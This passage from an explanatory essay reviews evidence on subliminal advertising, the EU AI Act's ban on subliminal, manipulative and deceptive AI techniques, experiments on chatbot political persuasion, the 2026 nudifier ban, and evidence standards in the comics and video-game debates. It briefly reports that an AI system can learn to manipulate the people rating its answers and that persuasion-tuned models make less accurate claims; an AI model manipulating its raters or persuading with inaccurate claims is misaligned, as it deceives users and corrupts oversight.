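Early broadcasters tried the technique, but none produced figures that later researchers could use. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's 352 flashes in one programme in 1958 led to no rise in calls. WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, ran a longer, more carefully designed test to see whether flashed messages would make viewers send more letters. In the autumn of 1957 it flashed "WRITE W-TWO" about every eleven seconds during half of its film programmes, changing the days from week to week. After two months its president,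 Murray Carpenter, told *Broadcasting* ("New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking") that "There's no 'feel' yet" and gave no counts. His engineer could sometimes see the message, so it was not reliably subliminal.

Trappey found only two studies that tested hidden messages on consumers in the marketplace, one in a cinema and one on live television. Melvin DeFleur and Robert Petranoff published the television study, *A Television Test of Subliminal Persuasion*, in 1959. It measured viewers' choices, but Trappey could not include it in the meta-analysis because it lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect size.

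More than half a century later Phil Tinline, a BBC producer, tried again with advice from Wolfgang Stroebe, one of the Dutch researchers. The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* describes how they gave 98 volunteers in a theatre crisps to make them thirsty and split them into two groups. Each group watched the same three-minute clip of a spy drama while the other was blindfolded, but one group's version flashed "Lipton" for 10 milliseconds every five seconds. Everyone then chose between iced tea and water. Slightly more of the people who had seen the flashes chose tea, but the difference was not significant. When Tinline excluded people who would always or never have chosen Lipton, the difference went slightly the other way.

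With about 49 people per group, this test could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.57 or larger, and many of the volunteers said they were not thirsty. Tinline did not think he had disproved the idea, but he had run into a practical difficulty that gets worse with a larger audience. A flash must be long enough to have an effect but too short to be seen. Elgendi and colleagues cite evidence that people can pick up meaning from images shown for only 13 milliseconds, while Vokey's account implies that much shorter flashes have no effect. Eyesight, attention, lighting and distance from the screen vary across a cinema, so no single duration is likely to suit everyone.

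### A month of self-help tapes

Sellers of subliminal self-help tapes claimed much larger and more lasting effects than any laboratory had found. One manufacturer quoted by Brannon and Brock said a 60-minute cassette could carry up to 85,000 positive suggestions, about 24 every second. When the psychologist Philip Merikle had sound engineers analyse commercial tapes in the 1980s, they found no sign of speech under the music and waves.

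In a trial published in 1991 as *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Pratkanis and two colleagues had 237 people who wanted a better memory or more self-esteem use commercial tapes for a month, following the manufacturers' instructions. The researchers swapped some of the labels, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. This let them separate the effect of the tape from the effect of the user's expectations. Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect. People improved somewhat on both memory and self-esteem whichever tape they used, which the researchers attributed to a placebo effect.

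Many users still believed in the tapes. *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says*, a 1990 Deseret News report on Pratkanis's research, noted that listening had changed none of 14 test scores. Yet people who got "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as people who got "memory" tapes to say that their self-esteem had improved.

In *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Merikle and Skanes (1992) report a similar trial of weight-loss tapes. They recruited overweight women who believed that such tapes might work and gave them real tapes, placebo tapes or no tapes. They weighed the women once a week for five weeks and found no evidence that the real tapes helped. These trials are good evidence against subliminal tapes but weaker evidence about flashed words, because a tape with no detectable speech may give the brain nothing to process.

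Tests have not supported claims about sexual images hidden in advertisements either. Vokey and his colleague Don Read hid the word "sex" in holiday slides to test Wilson Bryan Key's claim that it would make pictures more memorable. Viewers recognised those slides no better than others, both immediately and two days later. In Skeptical Inquirer (1999), psychologists who thought briefly flashed stimuli deserved serious study dismissed hidden images, backward messages in songs and self-help tapes, saying research had convincingly shown that none of them worked.

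Even a real laboratory effect would influence purchases only if it lasted until the viewer reached a shop. When Brannon and Brock reviewed the research in the 1990s, they found no evidence that a message below the threshold of awareness could affect anyone for longer than a few minutes. The Dutch and German experiments cannot show whether an effect lasts longer, because participants made their choices during the session or right after it. Elgendi and colleagues report that visible primes generally have stronger and longer-lasting effects on behaviour than subliminal ones, so an advertiser with a few seconds of screen time would probably do better to let people see the message.

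## The ban on subliminal techniques in the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a second European ban on subliminal techniques. The media directive already banned them from advertising on television and streaming services. The new ban was part of the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and forbids a short list of practices. A company that breaks one of these prohibitions now risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

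The officials behind the proposal illustrated it with imagined cases, such as an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that pushes the driver to keep going for longer than is safe. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) calls this example purely hypothetical. Commissioner Margrethe Vestager warned of an AI-powered toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, in *Regulating AI*, reviewed the research up to June 2023 and found "no concrete evidence" that AI had yet used subliminal techniques to manipulate anyone.

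### How the clause grew

The ban is Article 5(1)(a) of the Act. Its wording changed a good deal in three years of negotiation.

| Version | Forbidden techniques | Intent or effect | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Subliminal | Intent only | Physical or psychological |
| Position of the member states' governments, November 2022 | Subliminal | Either | Physical or psychological |
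| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Either | Significant harm of any kind |
| Final Act, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Either | Significant harm of any kind |

Some researchers had wanted to delete the word "subliminal" from the proposal because the evidence for such techniques was so poor. Others thought the ban missed the real danger. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) argued in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that AI's power to manipulate lies in finding and exploiting each person's particular weaknesses, and has little to do with hidden stimuli.

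Parliament responded by extending the ban on subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones. It also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which covered financial losses but excluded minor injuries of any kind. Parliament's version exempted approved therapies if the patient had consented. The final article has no such exemption, though the Act's preamble protects lawful medical treatment.

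### What a regulator has to establish

On 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply, the European Commission published its interpretation of the clause in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They set out four conditions that must all hold, with a causal link between them, for the ban to apply.

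The ban applies only if a company has sold, supplied or used an AI system. The Act does not cover someone who splices a hidden frame into a film by hand, whatever effect the frame has on the audience.

The system must also deploy one of the three kinds of technique. The Act defines none of them. The Commission's examples of subliminal ones include words flashed during a video, speech masked by other sounds and faint vibrations on the skin. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another. This goes well beyond what psychologists call subliminal. Tegan Cohen describes a budget airline's website that preselects a seat for a fee and puts the free option in small print at the bottom of the page, where any customer who looks can read it.

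The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that exploit biases or vulnerabilities to undermine free choice, including techniques that a person notices but cannot resist. A technique can count as manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it, since a system can become manipulative through its training data or through training in which manipulating the people who rate its answers earns higher ratings. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, such as a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong is usually outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but the Commission makes an exception for sensitive settings such as health and elections.

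The technique must then have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour, that is, substantially reducing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. The Commission borrowed the idea from EU consumer law, under which an authority need not prove that any customer behaved differently, only that the practice could have swayed an average consumer. Where a system tailors its influence to one person, the authority may instead consider how it could affect that person.

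The Commission gives an example of each route. For the objective, it describes a chatbot designed to push people into ruinous financial decisions by flashing brief visual cues and embedding inaudible signals in advertisements. For the effect, it describes a well-being chatbot that urges users to exercise to excess without rest or water, until one of them has a heart attack. Its provider wanted to make people healthier, but would still break the law if it had not taken proper precautions.

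The ban applies only if the changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An authority should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging self-harm qualifies, while bruises or temporary discomfort normally do not.

Finally, it must be plausible that the technique caused the harm by changing the person's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as a fifth condition. The Commission wants authorities to judge the causal link by objective criteria, including scientific ones, and to ask whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. There is no such link if a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knew nothing about.

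### The popcorn test

Even if James Vicary's popcorn story were true and an AI system had timed the flashes, the AI Act would probably allow the campaign, because selling 57.5 percent more popcorn does not significantly harm anyone. The media directive would forbid the same advertisement on European television or a streaming service even if nobody bought anything, because its ban has no condition about effects.

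An authority that proves a company meant to manipulate people does not have to prove that their behaviour changed, but it must still show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. A technique that does nothing cannot make harm likely, so a company accused of flashing hidden words could defend itself by citing the experiments that found no effect.

A technique with a small effect would be a harder case. Suppose a trading app flashes the name of a very risky product and the flash has the small effect Trappey reported after removing two results, which is a generous assumption. About 53 users in a hundred would choose the product, against 47 without the flash. The six additional users could suffer serious losses. Yet the Commission says a "minor influence" is not a material distortion, and the flash would hardly affect the average user. The consumer-law test the Commission relies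 on is explicitly not statistical, so the authority would have no set percentage to apply and would have to decide for itself whether six more users in a hundred is enough.

The evidence test is weak because "plausible" and "reasonably likely" are low standards, and a popular belief about a threat is usually plausible. The Commission writes in its guidelines that AI heightens the risk of sophisticated subliminal manipulation, but the footnotes to that part cite only the Act's preamble and the media directive, not any experiment. Its account of manipulative techniques, by contrast, cites research on how AI systems learn to game their training. Authorities assess the evidence in each case, not the evidence for having the rule, so the ban could stay in force indefinitely without anyone ever being found to have broken it.

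The commentary on the ban contains no example of anyone being caught under it. The guidelines came too early to draw on any enforcement, and neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, cites a fine or ruling under the clause. Denemark looks for subliminal techniques in real disinformation, and takes the examples from elections and wartime propaganda. A lack of cases would be hard to interpret, because companies may not use hidden stimuli or regulators may not be able to detect them. Tegan Cohen points out that offenders will not report themselves, and that a hidden message is arguably no longer subliminal once a viewer notices it. An inspector with access to the software could still find a frame that lasts ten milliseconds, but would need a reason to look.

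### A revived panic, or foresight?

Patrick Grady argued against the ban in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Grady traced the fear to Vicary's hoax and argued that there was no agreement on whether subliminal techniques worked or even on what "subliminal" meant. Because perceptual thresholds vary with age and health, Grady argued, the same flash could be legal for one viewer and illegal for another. Grady also argued that other laws already covered the plausible abuses and that the ban would discourage useful products, such as a dieting device that dulls hunger with imperceptible vibrations or therapy that uses subliminal stimuli to bring back memories.

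The point about definition has held up best, since the final Act still doesn't define subliminal techniques. The list of lost products is less persuasive, because most of them would not cause the significant harm that the ban requires. The Commission has since said that the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, or a language-learning system that uses them openly and with the learner's consent. A firm might still drop such a product rather than rely on non-binding guidelines and risk a fine of up to 7 percent of its turnover, but that is a much smaller loss than Grady feared.

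Grady's alternative, which deserves more attention than it got, would put undisclosed subliminal techniques in the Act's "high-risk" category, where companies must have their systems assessed, meet transparency requirements and monitor the systems after release. Regulators would then learn what the techniques were for and whether they had any effect. A prohibition gives companies no reason to investigate this and discourages them from publishing what they find.

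The legal scholar Rostam Neuwirth defends the ban as a precaution. Grady reports that Neuwirth, in a book on the subliminal effects of AI, admits how difficult it is "to point to or even conceive of" an AI system that uses subliminal techniques today. But he argues that the rule alerts people to the danger and makes developers of future technology more careful. That argument alone would support a ban on almost anything someone might invent, so it also needs some reason to think that AI could influence people subliminally when cinema projectors could not.

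A single flashed message is unlikely to suit a whole audience, but Zhong and colleagues suggest that an AI system on a personal device could, in principle, learn one user's threshold for noticing a flash, try different durations and messages, and keep whatever worked. No published experiment shows this happening, and adjusting the flash would not by itself make hidden words more persuasive. Bermúdez and colleagues note that the known effects of subliminal messages are very brief and seem to trigger only actions people already intended.

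A large online platform could easily test whether personalised subliminal messages work. Detecting an effect as small as d = 0.01 takes about 160,000 people per group. No psychology department could recruit that many, but a platform with ten million users could run the test in an afternoon. If the messages do work, a company will probably know long before any regulator does.

Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, tried to salvage the ban by defining "subliminal technique" more broadly. Under their definition, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs, even if the stimulus is in plain view. One of their examples is a message that Uber sent to drivers who were about to log off, telling them how few dollars they needed to reach an arbitrary target. Another is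 the order of search results. In a 2014 study, reordering the same 30 results shifted voting preferences by more than 20 percent, and many participants did not notice.

The Commission's guidelines describe subliminal techniques in almost the same words. Designers can apply the definition by checking for its three kinds of unawareness, then asking whether the technique impairs users' judgement and might harm them. But the definition is so broad that, as Bermúdez and colleagues accept, it covers any message refined by repeated testing to maximise its influence, including much of modern advertising. Only the ban's conditions on distortion and harm keep it from being equally broad.

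The two sides are therefore often arguing about different things. Experiments with flashed brand names test the effects of hidden stimuli and provide little evidence about search rankings, and studies of search rankings don't make Vicary's claims about flashed messages more credible.

### Is bypassing someone's judgement wrong in itself?

Some defenders of such bans hold, as the FCC did in 1974, that it does not matter whether the technique works. Tegan Cohen gives a philosophical basis for this view, describing manipulation as hidden influence that often exploits weaknesses in how people decide. It wrongs people by taking away their chance to notice the influence and think about it, and Cohen argues that good intentions do not excuse it. If a film-maker flashes pictures of diseased lungs to make smokers quit, the smokers still lose the chance to consider the appeal and reject it. Cohen allows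 exceptions where someone's welfare is at stake, but expects them to be rare.

Unlike a concern with harm, the argument explains why a learner's consent makes subliminal language lessons acceptable and why people resent a hidden message that failed. It fits the media directive well, since that ban has no harm condition, but it fits the AI Act badly. The Commission says that the Act's ban protects autonomy and human dignity, yet it allows the quit-smoking chatbot because the chatbot does more good than harm. On Cohen's account, a covert version of that chatbot would be close to a textbook case of manipulation.

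One difficulty with the ban is that a technique that cannot influence anyone has not bypassed anyone's judgement, so only the attempt is left to condemn. We punish attempted fraud partly because fraud often succeeds, and someone who fails may succeed next time. Someone who tries to rob a bank by hypnotising the cashier over the telephone has bad intentions, but a legislature would not need a special law against it. The weaker the evidence that subliminal messages can work, the more using them resembles that kind of attempt.

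The argument also covers too much, since it implies that unnoticed background music in shops is as wrong as hidden flashes. Someone could accept that conclusion and still not want the state to act on it, but they would then need a criterion other than the wrong itself for deciding which cases to regulate.

Cohen sees this problem. Manipulation is ancient, and Cohen calls the hope of eradicating it "fanciful". Cohen argues that regulating AI is justified because it poses a greater threat, since machine learning can uncover an individual's weaknesses and adapt its appeals at enormous scale without getting tired. These are claims about what AI systems can do, and they need evidence. The autonomy argument can therefore support a ban on covert messages if the ban costs almost nothing and carries a modest penalty, but it cannot show that such messages belong among the gravest dangers of AI, with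 the highest fines in the Act. It also gives no help in choosing between targets.

### What the evidence on AI persuasion points to

The best evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from ordinary conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much participants' agreement changed. Conversation persuaded people roughly 40 to 50 percent more than reading a fixed message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

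The researchers also tested what made a model persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. But the researchers checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

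*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* the same week and reported a second set of preregistered experiments. Voters talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election, and they knew it was an AI. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, opposition voters moved by about ten points. The chatbots mostly used factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate, and made little use of psychological tricks.

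These results do not settle whether personalisation makes a model more persuasive. Earlier, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, and their result suggests that the personal profile, which worries many supporters of the ban, matters less than the arguments the model supplies.

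All the participants had volunteered, and the researchers recorded opinions or voting intentions, not votes. The studies also don't show whether voters would choose to spend ten minutes with a partisan chatbot. Still, this evidence is far stronger than any that exists for hidden stimuli. It comes from large randomized experiments in which people could read the conversations for themselves and the effects lasted for weeks.

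Article 5(1)(a) covers very little political persuasion by chatbots. A chatbot that openly argues its case with accurate information is doing what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, which it would be odd for a democracy to forbid. A chatbot that persuades with false claims might count as deceptive, particularly in an election. The authority would still have to identify significant harm, and voting for a different candidate is not a physical, psychological or financial injury. Tegan Cohen raised this problem with the 2021 draft, and the final Act's broader wording has not clearly solved it. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that political profiling could affect citizens significantly without doing them significant harm, and Denemark calls the phrase "significant harm" ambiguous.

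If lawmakers started from the experiments, they would worry less about messages people cannot perceive and more about whether chatbots' claims are accurate, who trained the chatbots to persuade, and on whose behalf. Disclosure and testing rules suit those concerns better than a prohibition, because chatbots that argue from evidence can also talk people out of false beliefs.

### A ban that followed documented harm

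In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to the same article. They cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and systems, known as "nudifiers", that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act included neither ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the member states' governments and Parliament both introduced the idea in March 2026.

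In between, a scandal had broken over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a global outcry over people using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. In comments filed with the Council of the European Union, Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay a package that companies were waiting for, while Ireland supported them. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

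The prohibitions covering nudifiers have no significant-harm condition and do not need one, because the image itself is the injury. No experiment is needed to show that a nudifier produces nude pictures, and no causal chain has to be traced through someone's unconscious. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats non-consensual intimate material as a form of sexual violence and abuse. The argument from autonomy is also strongest here, because the lack of consent is a large part of the wrong and the wrong clearly occurs.

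Legislators instead applied the evidence test to the company's conduct. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make the banned images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An inspector can check both by trying to make the system produce an image. A business that uses an AI system is liable only if it does so to make the banned material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, consensual images or simple edits such as a brighter background.

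The ban may not reduce the number of images. The Act does not cover private individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, although criminal law may. A determined person can also modify a freely available model at home, and a provider is not responsible for results that require significant technical modification. Removing the easy tools should prevent many images if most abusers use only those tools, but abusers who are willing to look further will find substitutes, much as the app developers in the streak example replaced their counter with a hungry pet. Researchers could compare the number of reported images before and after 2 December if someone was already counting them before that date.

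## Comic books, violent video games and the evidence put to lawmakers and courts

The ban on nudifiers did not depend on experiments. Critics of comic books and violent video games, however, claimed that fictional violence makes children behave worse in real life, so they needed evidence about what children did after reading or playing. A US Senate subcommittee, the British Parliament and the US Supreme Court each considered such a claim and reached different results, largely because they demanded different amounts of proof.

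### Wertham and the Senate

Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that more than 600 comic books were on sale in the United States in the early 1950s, and that over 95 percent of elementary-school-age children read them regularly. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated young delinquents, believed that comics were corrupting them. He argued this in his 1954 book *Seduction of the Innocent* through stories of individual children. He wanted the government to restrict sales of "crime comics" to the young, and he defined the term so broadly that it included Superman.

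A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency heard Wertham and other witnesses in New York that spring. Its findings appeared the following March in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Most of the experts the subcommittee consulted thought crime comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent. Many thought heavy reading was a symptom of emotional trouble rather than a cause. Judges had cited young offenders who said they got their ideas from comics, but the report noted that behavioural scientists gave little weight to such explanations, since children can hardly be expected to understand their own behaviour.

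The report also summarised a 1949 critique by Professor Frederic Thrasher, who argued that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. Wertham said he had compared delinquents with other children, but he never described the comparison group or published the figures. The comparison matters because if 95 percent of all children read comics, about 95 of every 100 delinquents will read them even if comics have no effect. Thrasher concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that comics did or did not contribute to delinquency.

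The senators recommended action anyway, writing that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of giving children a concentrated diet of crime and horror. They argued that standards should remove whatever might harm children, not only what research had proved harmful. They asked for studies that would follow the same children for several years, but opposed putting off all precautions until the results came in. They left publishers to regulate themselves rather than proposing censorship, but warned that the country would find "other ways and means" if self-regulation failed.

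### The Comics Code

The publishers' new trade association had already adopted a code on 26 October 1954. Under it, reviewers would inspect comics before printing and put a seal on those they approved.

Some of the code's rules addressed the threat Wertham described, that children would copy the crimes they read about. Comics could not explain the details of a crime, make criminals glamorous or advertise knives. Other rules had no obvious connection with delinquency. Publishers could not treat divorce humorously, show judges or policemen in a way that bred disrespect, or depict vampires or werewolves. The code banned horror comics but allowed crime comics, Wertham's main target, if they followed its rules. Tilley notes that Wertham was not "entirely satisfied with the result".

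According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, bad publicity was hurting sales when the industry adopted the code, which lasted until 2011. Like the broadcasters who gave up subliminal messages in 1957, the publishers had a commercial reason to reassure the public whether or not the threat was real. About 200 children wrote to the subcommittee to defend their comics, and some pointed out that the works of Poe and Shakespeare were also full of murder.

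The New York legislature passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a ruling on video games, credits Wertham's crusade with persuading the legislators.

### The British Act of 1955

In Britain, churches, teachers and newspapers were also demanding a law. A secret memorandum from three ministers, the National Archives' *Horror Comics* (1954), set out the case that the Archbishop of Canterbury had put to them. The courts could already stop obscene publications, which in practice meant sexual ones. The Archbishop argued that horror comics were at least as harmful to children, so the courts should have the same power over them. The ministers worried about how to define a horror comic without exposing harmless comics to prosecution.

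The UK Parliament's *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955* makes it an offence to publish or sell picture stories that portray crime, violence or "incidents of a repulsive or horrible nature" if the work as a whole "would tend to corrupt" a child who came across it. The maximum penalty was four months in prison and a fine of £100. A prosecutor did not have to show that the comic had affected any child.

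In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1955), the Labour MP Horace King quoted Wertham's view that comics immunised "a whole generation against pity". His colleague Roy Jenkins answered that people knew too little about the effects of reading to be so certain, and that Wertham's work was disputed in America. The Home Secretary, Gwilym Lloyd-George, admitted that it was hard to make a case for legislating against "a mischief which has not fully developed". He said the public outcry and the announcement of the bill had already stopped publication of horror comics in Britain, but that without a law the problem would return and be worse.

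To reassure critics, the government had accepted that prosecutions in England and Wales would need the Attorney General's consent and that the Act would expire at the end of 1965 unless Parliament decided otherwise. Hansard (1974) records only two prosecutions there by 1974, both in 1970, so there had been none in the Act's first ten years. Hansard (1982) reports that officials had by then referred 48 cases to the Director of Public Prosecutions, and that the two decided in court had both ended in convictions.

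The UK Parliament nevertheless kept the Act, which was still on the statute book in May 2023. Ten years without a prosecution might mean that the law had deterred publishers, or that the comics would not have come back anyway. The expiry date forced Parliament to decide, but the Act did not require anyone to collect the evidence that would have helped.

### What Wertham altered

Wertham died in 1981, and his papers stayed closed to nearly all researchers until 2010. Tilley was reading them for a different project when she noticed that the case notes did not match his book. *Seducing the Innocent* (Tilley, 2012) documents the discrepancies. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes several of them, and *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (Tilley, 2019) describes three more.

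A 15-year-old patient named Carlisle told the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham that the comic *Crime Must Pay the Penalty* was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups. In his book *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham made Carlisle's words appear to come from five boys aged 13 to 15.

He also left out facts that suggested other explanations. He linked *Batman* to a 13-year-old on probation for sexually abusing a younger boy. According to the notes, this patient preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a girl named Dorothy, but did not mention that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had trouble reading. He had never met her, because she was a colleague's patient.

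Some details were wrong. In the book, an 11-year-old called Gerald fires an air gun at a policeman. According to the notes, another boy in the group fired it, and the real Gerald did not own one. Wertham said that a boy named Ralph, who had nearly strangled a younger child, was 11 and had learned from comics that people do such things. Ralph was 13, and nobody at the clinic had met him. A Salvation Army worker had passed on the story, which came mostly from Ralph's mother, who had not seen the attack. Ralph had said he liked Batman and Superman and stressed that they caught murderers and robbers.

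The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's verdict that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". Her findings mean that nobody should rely on a case in *Seduction of the Innocent* without checking the notes. But Tilley herself says that some of the evidence was unaltered, and Carlisle really did say that a comic taught him about burglary. (He also said that "Movies help a lot", which Wertham omitted.)

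The files do not show that comics were harmless, either. Tilley suggests that the boy behind "Gerald", whom older boys had abused, found hope in stories of ordinary people who become strong. That is plausible, but like Wertham's explanations, it is a guess from one case history. Even if Wertham had copied every quotation faithfully, his book would still have lacked a proper comparison with other children. Thrasher had pointed this out five years before the book was published, so the senators could have known the case was weak without seeing the files.

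### How researchers measure aggression

The research on violent video games is much better than anything Wertham offered. It includes experiments in which researchers assign some people to play a violent game and others a non-violent one. Researchers can't let volunteers hit each other, though, so they use substitutes for violence.

The most common laboratory test of aggression in video game research is the competitive reaction time task. The volunteer competes against an opponent, usually imaginary, to press a button faster, and chooses the volume and length of the noise blast the loser will hear. Louder or longer blasts count as more aggressive. Other tests measure aggressive thoughts. In one, children fill in the missing letter of "explo_e", and "explode" counts as more aggressive than "explore".

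Critics doubt that researchers can learn much about fights from these tests. A volunteer who sends a loud noise is following the rules of a game that the experimenter has approved, and the opponent can do the same in return. Scoring is also inconsistent. Researchers can use the first, average or loudest blast, and can count volume, length or both. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, report that more than 125 papers have used the task and scored it in more than 155 ways, which makes chance findings more likely.

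The games may also differ in more than violence. If the violent game is harder, its players may be irritable because they kept losing.

Surveys can cover real fights, but they have their own weaknesses. Aggressive children may prefer violent games, so a correlation does not show which came first. Most surveys also rely on young people to report both their play and their aggression, and some teenagers exaggerate everything for fun. Przybylski and Weinstein point out that this could make a Spider-Man game look like a cause of teenage promiscuity. Researchers can also choose how to score the answers. In three papers based on the same data from Singapore, researchers calculated exposure to violent games in three different ways.

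### The dispute over the size of the effect

The main theory behind the claim of harm is the general aggression model, in which repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, and so makes aggressive feelings and acts more likely. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Craig Anderson and colleagues concluded that playing violent games is linked to aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and is "a causal risk factor for long-term harmful outcomes".

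Joseph Hilgard and colleagues later reanalysed the same data and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The signs were particularly strong among studies the original team had rated as following best practice. Correcting for the bias reduced the estimated effects, but it barely changed the link between violent games and self-reported aggression in surveys. Across 37 studies with 29,113 participants, that correlation was r = 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in aggression between people.

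The two camps disagree less about whether the surveys show a correlation than about what produces it. Przybylski and Weinstein tried to settle part of this with a preregistered study. They recruited 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, matched to census data, and a parent or other carer for each. The adolescents named the three games they had played most in the past month and said how long they played them. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether the official European rating marked each game as violent. The carers separately rated how often their child fought, bullied others or misbehaved in similar ways, so that no one person reported on both the games and the aggression.

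The researchers calculated that 443 participants would give them a 99 percent chance of detecting a correlation of r = 0.20, and they recruited more than twice as many. On average, the adolescents played violent games for about two hours a day. Carers did not rate those who played more as more aggressive, and the researchers found no level of play beyond which aggression rose.

This is good evidence against a correlation as large as 0.2 between violent games and the bad behaviour that carers notice, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because a sample of this size would usually miss an r of 0.05. Carers also don't see everything that happens at school. Still, the contrast with the earlier surveys suggests that some of the usual correlation comes from asking the same teenager about both gaming and behaviour.

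Defenders of the claim can reply that no single method has to prove it alone. Experiments show that the game has some effect, surveys cover real behaviour, and longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time, show that heavy play comes before the rise in aggression. This is a reasonable way to argue, and it is how scientists linked smoking to cancer, but it works best when the methods have different weaknesses. Agreement among the three kinds of study is weaker evidence if researchers chose their measures flexibly in all of them and journals preferred positive results. Longitudinal studies also cannot rule out that something else, such as a violent home, led both to the games and to the later aggression.

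Professional bodies have also disagreed. Six American medical and psychological associations said in 2000 that over 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal link between media violence and aggression in some children. In 2005 the American Psychological Association said in a resolution that violent games increase aggressive behaviour. Przybylski and Weinstein note that the association's media psychology division and reviews for the Australian and Swedish governments found no actionable evidence of this.

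### What California had to prove

In 2005 California banned shops from selling or renting certain violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The law covered games that let players kill, maim or sexually assault a human image in ways that were offensive by community standards and left the game without serious value for minors. The industry sued, the courts blocked the law before anyone could enforce it, and in June 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two.

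Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects video games as it protects books and films. Obscenity is an exception but violence is not, he said, citing the gore in Grimm's fairy tales and Homer. A law that restricts protected speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. California therefore had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

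California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing studies. Scalia answered that such a prediction was enough only under weaker forms of review. Under strict scrutiny, he wrote, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

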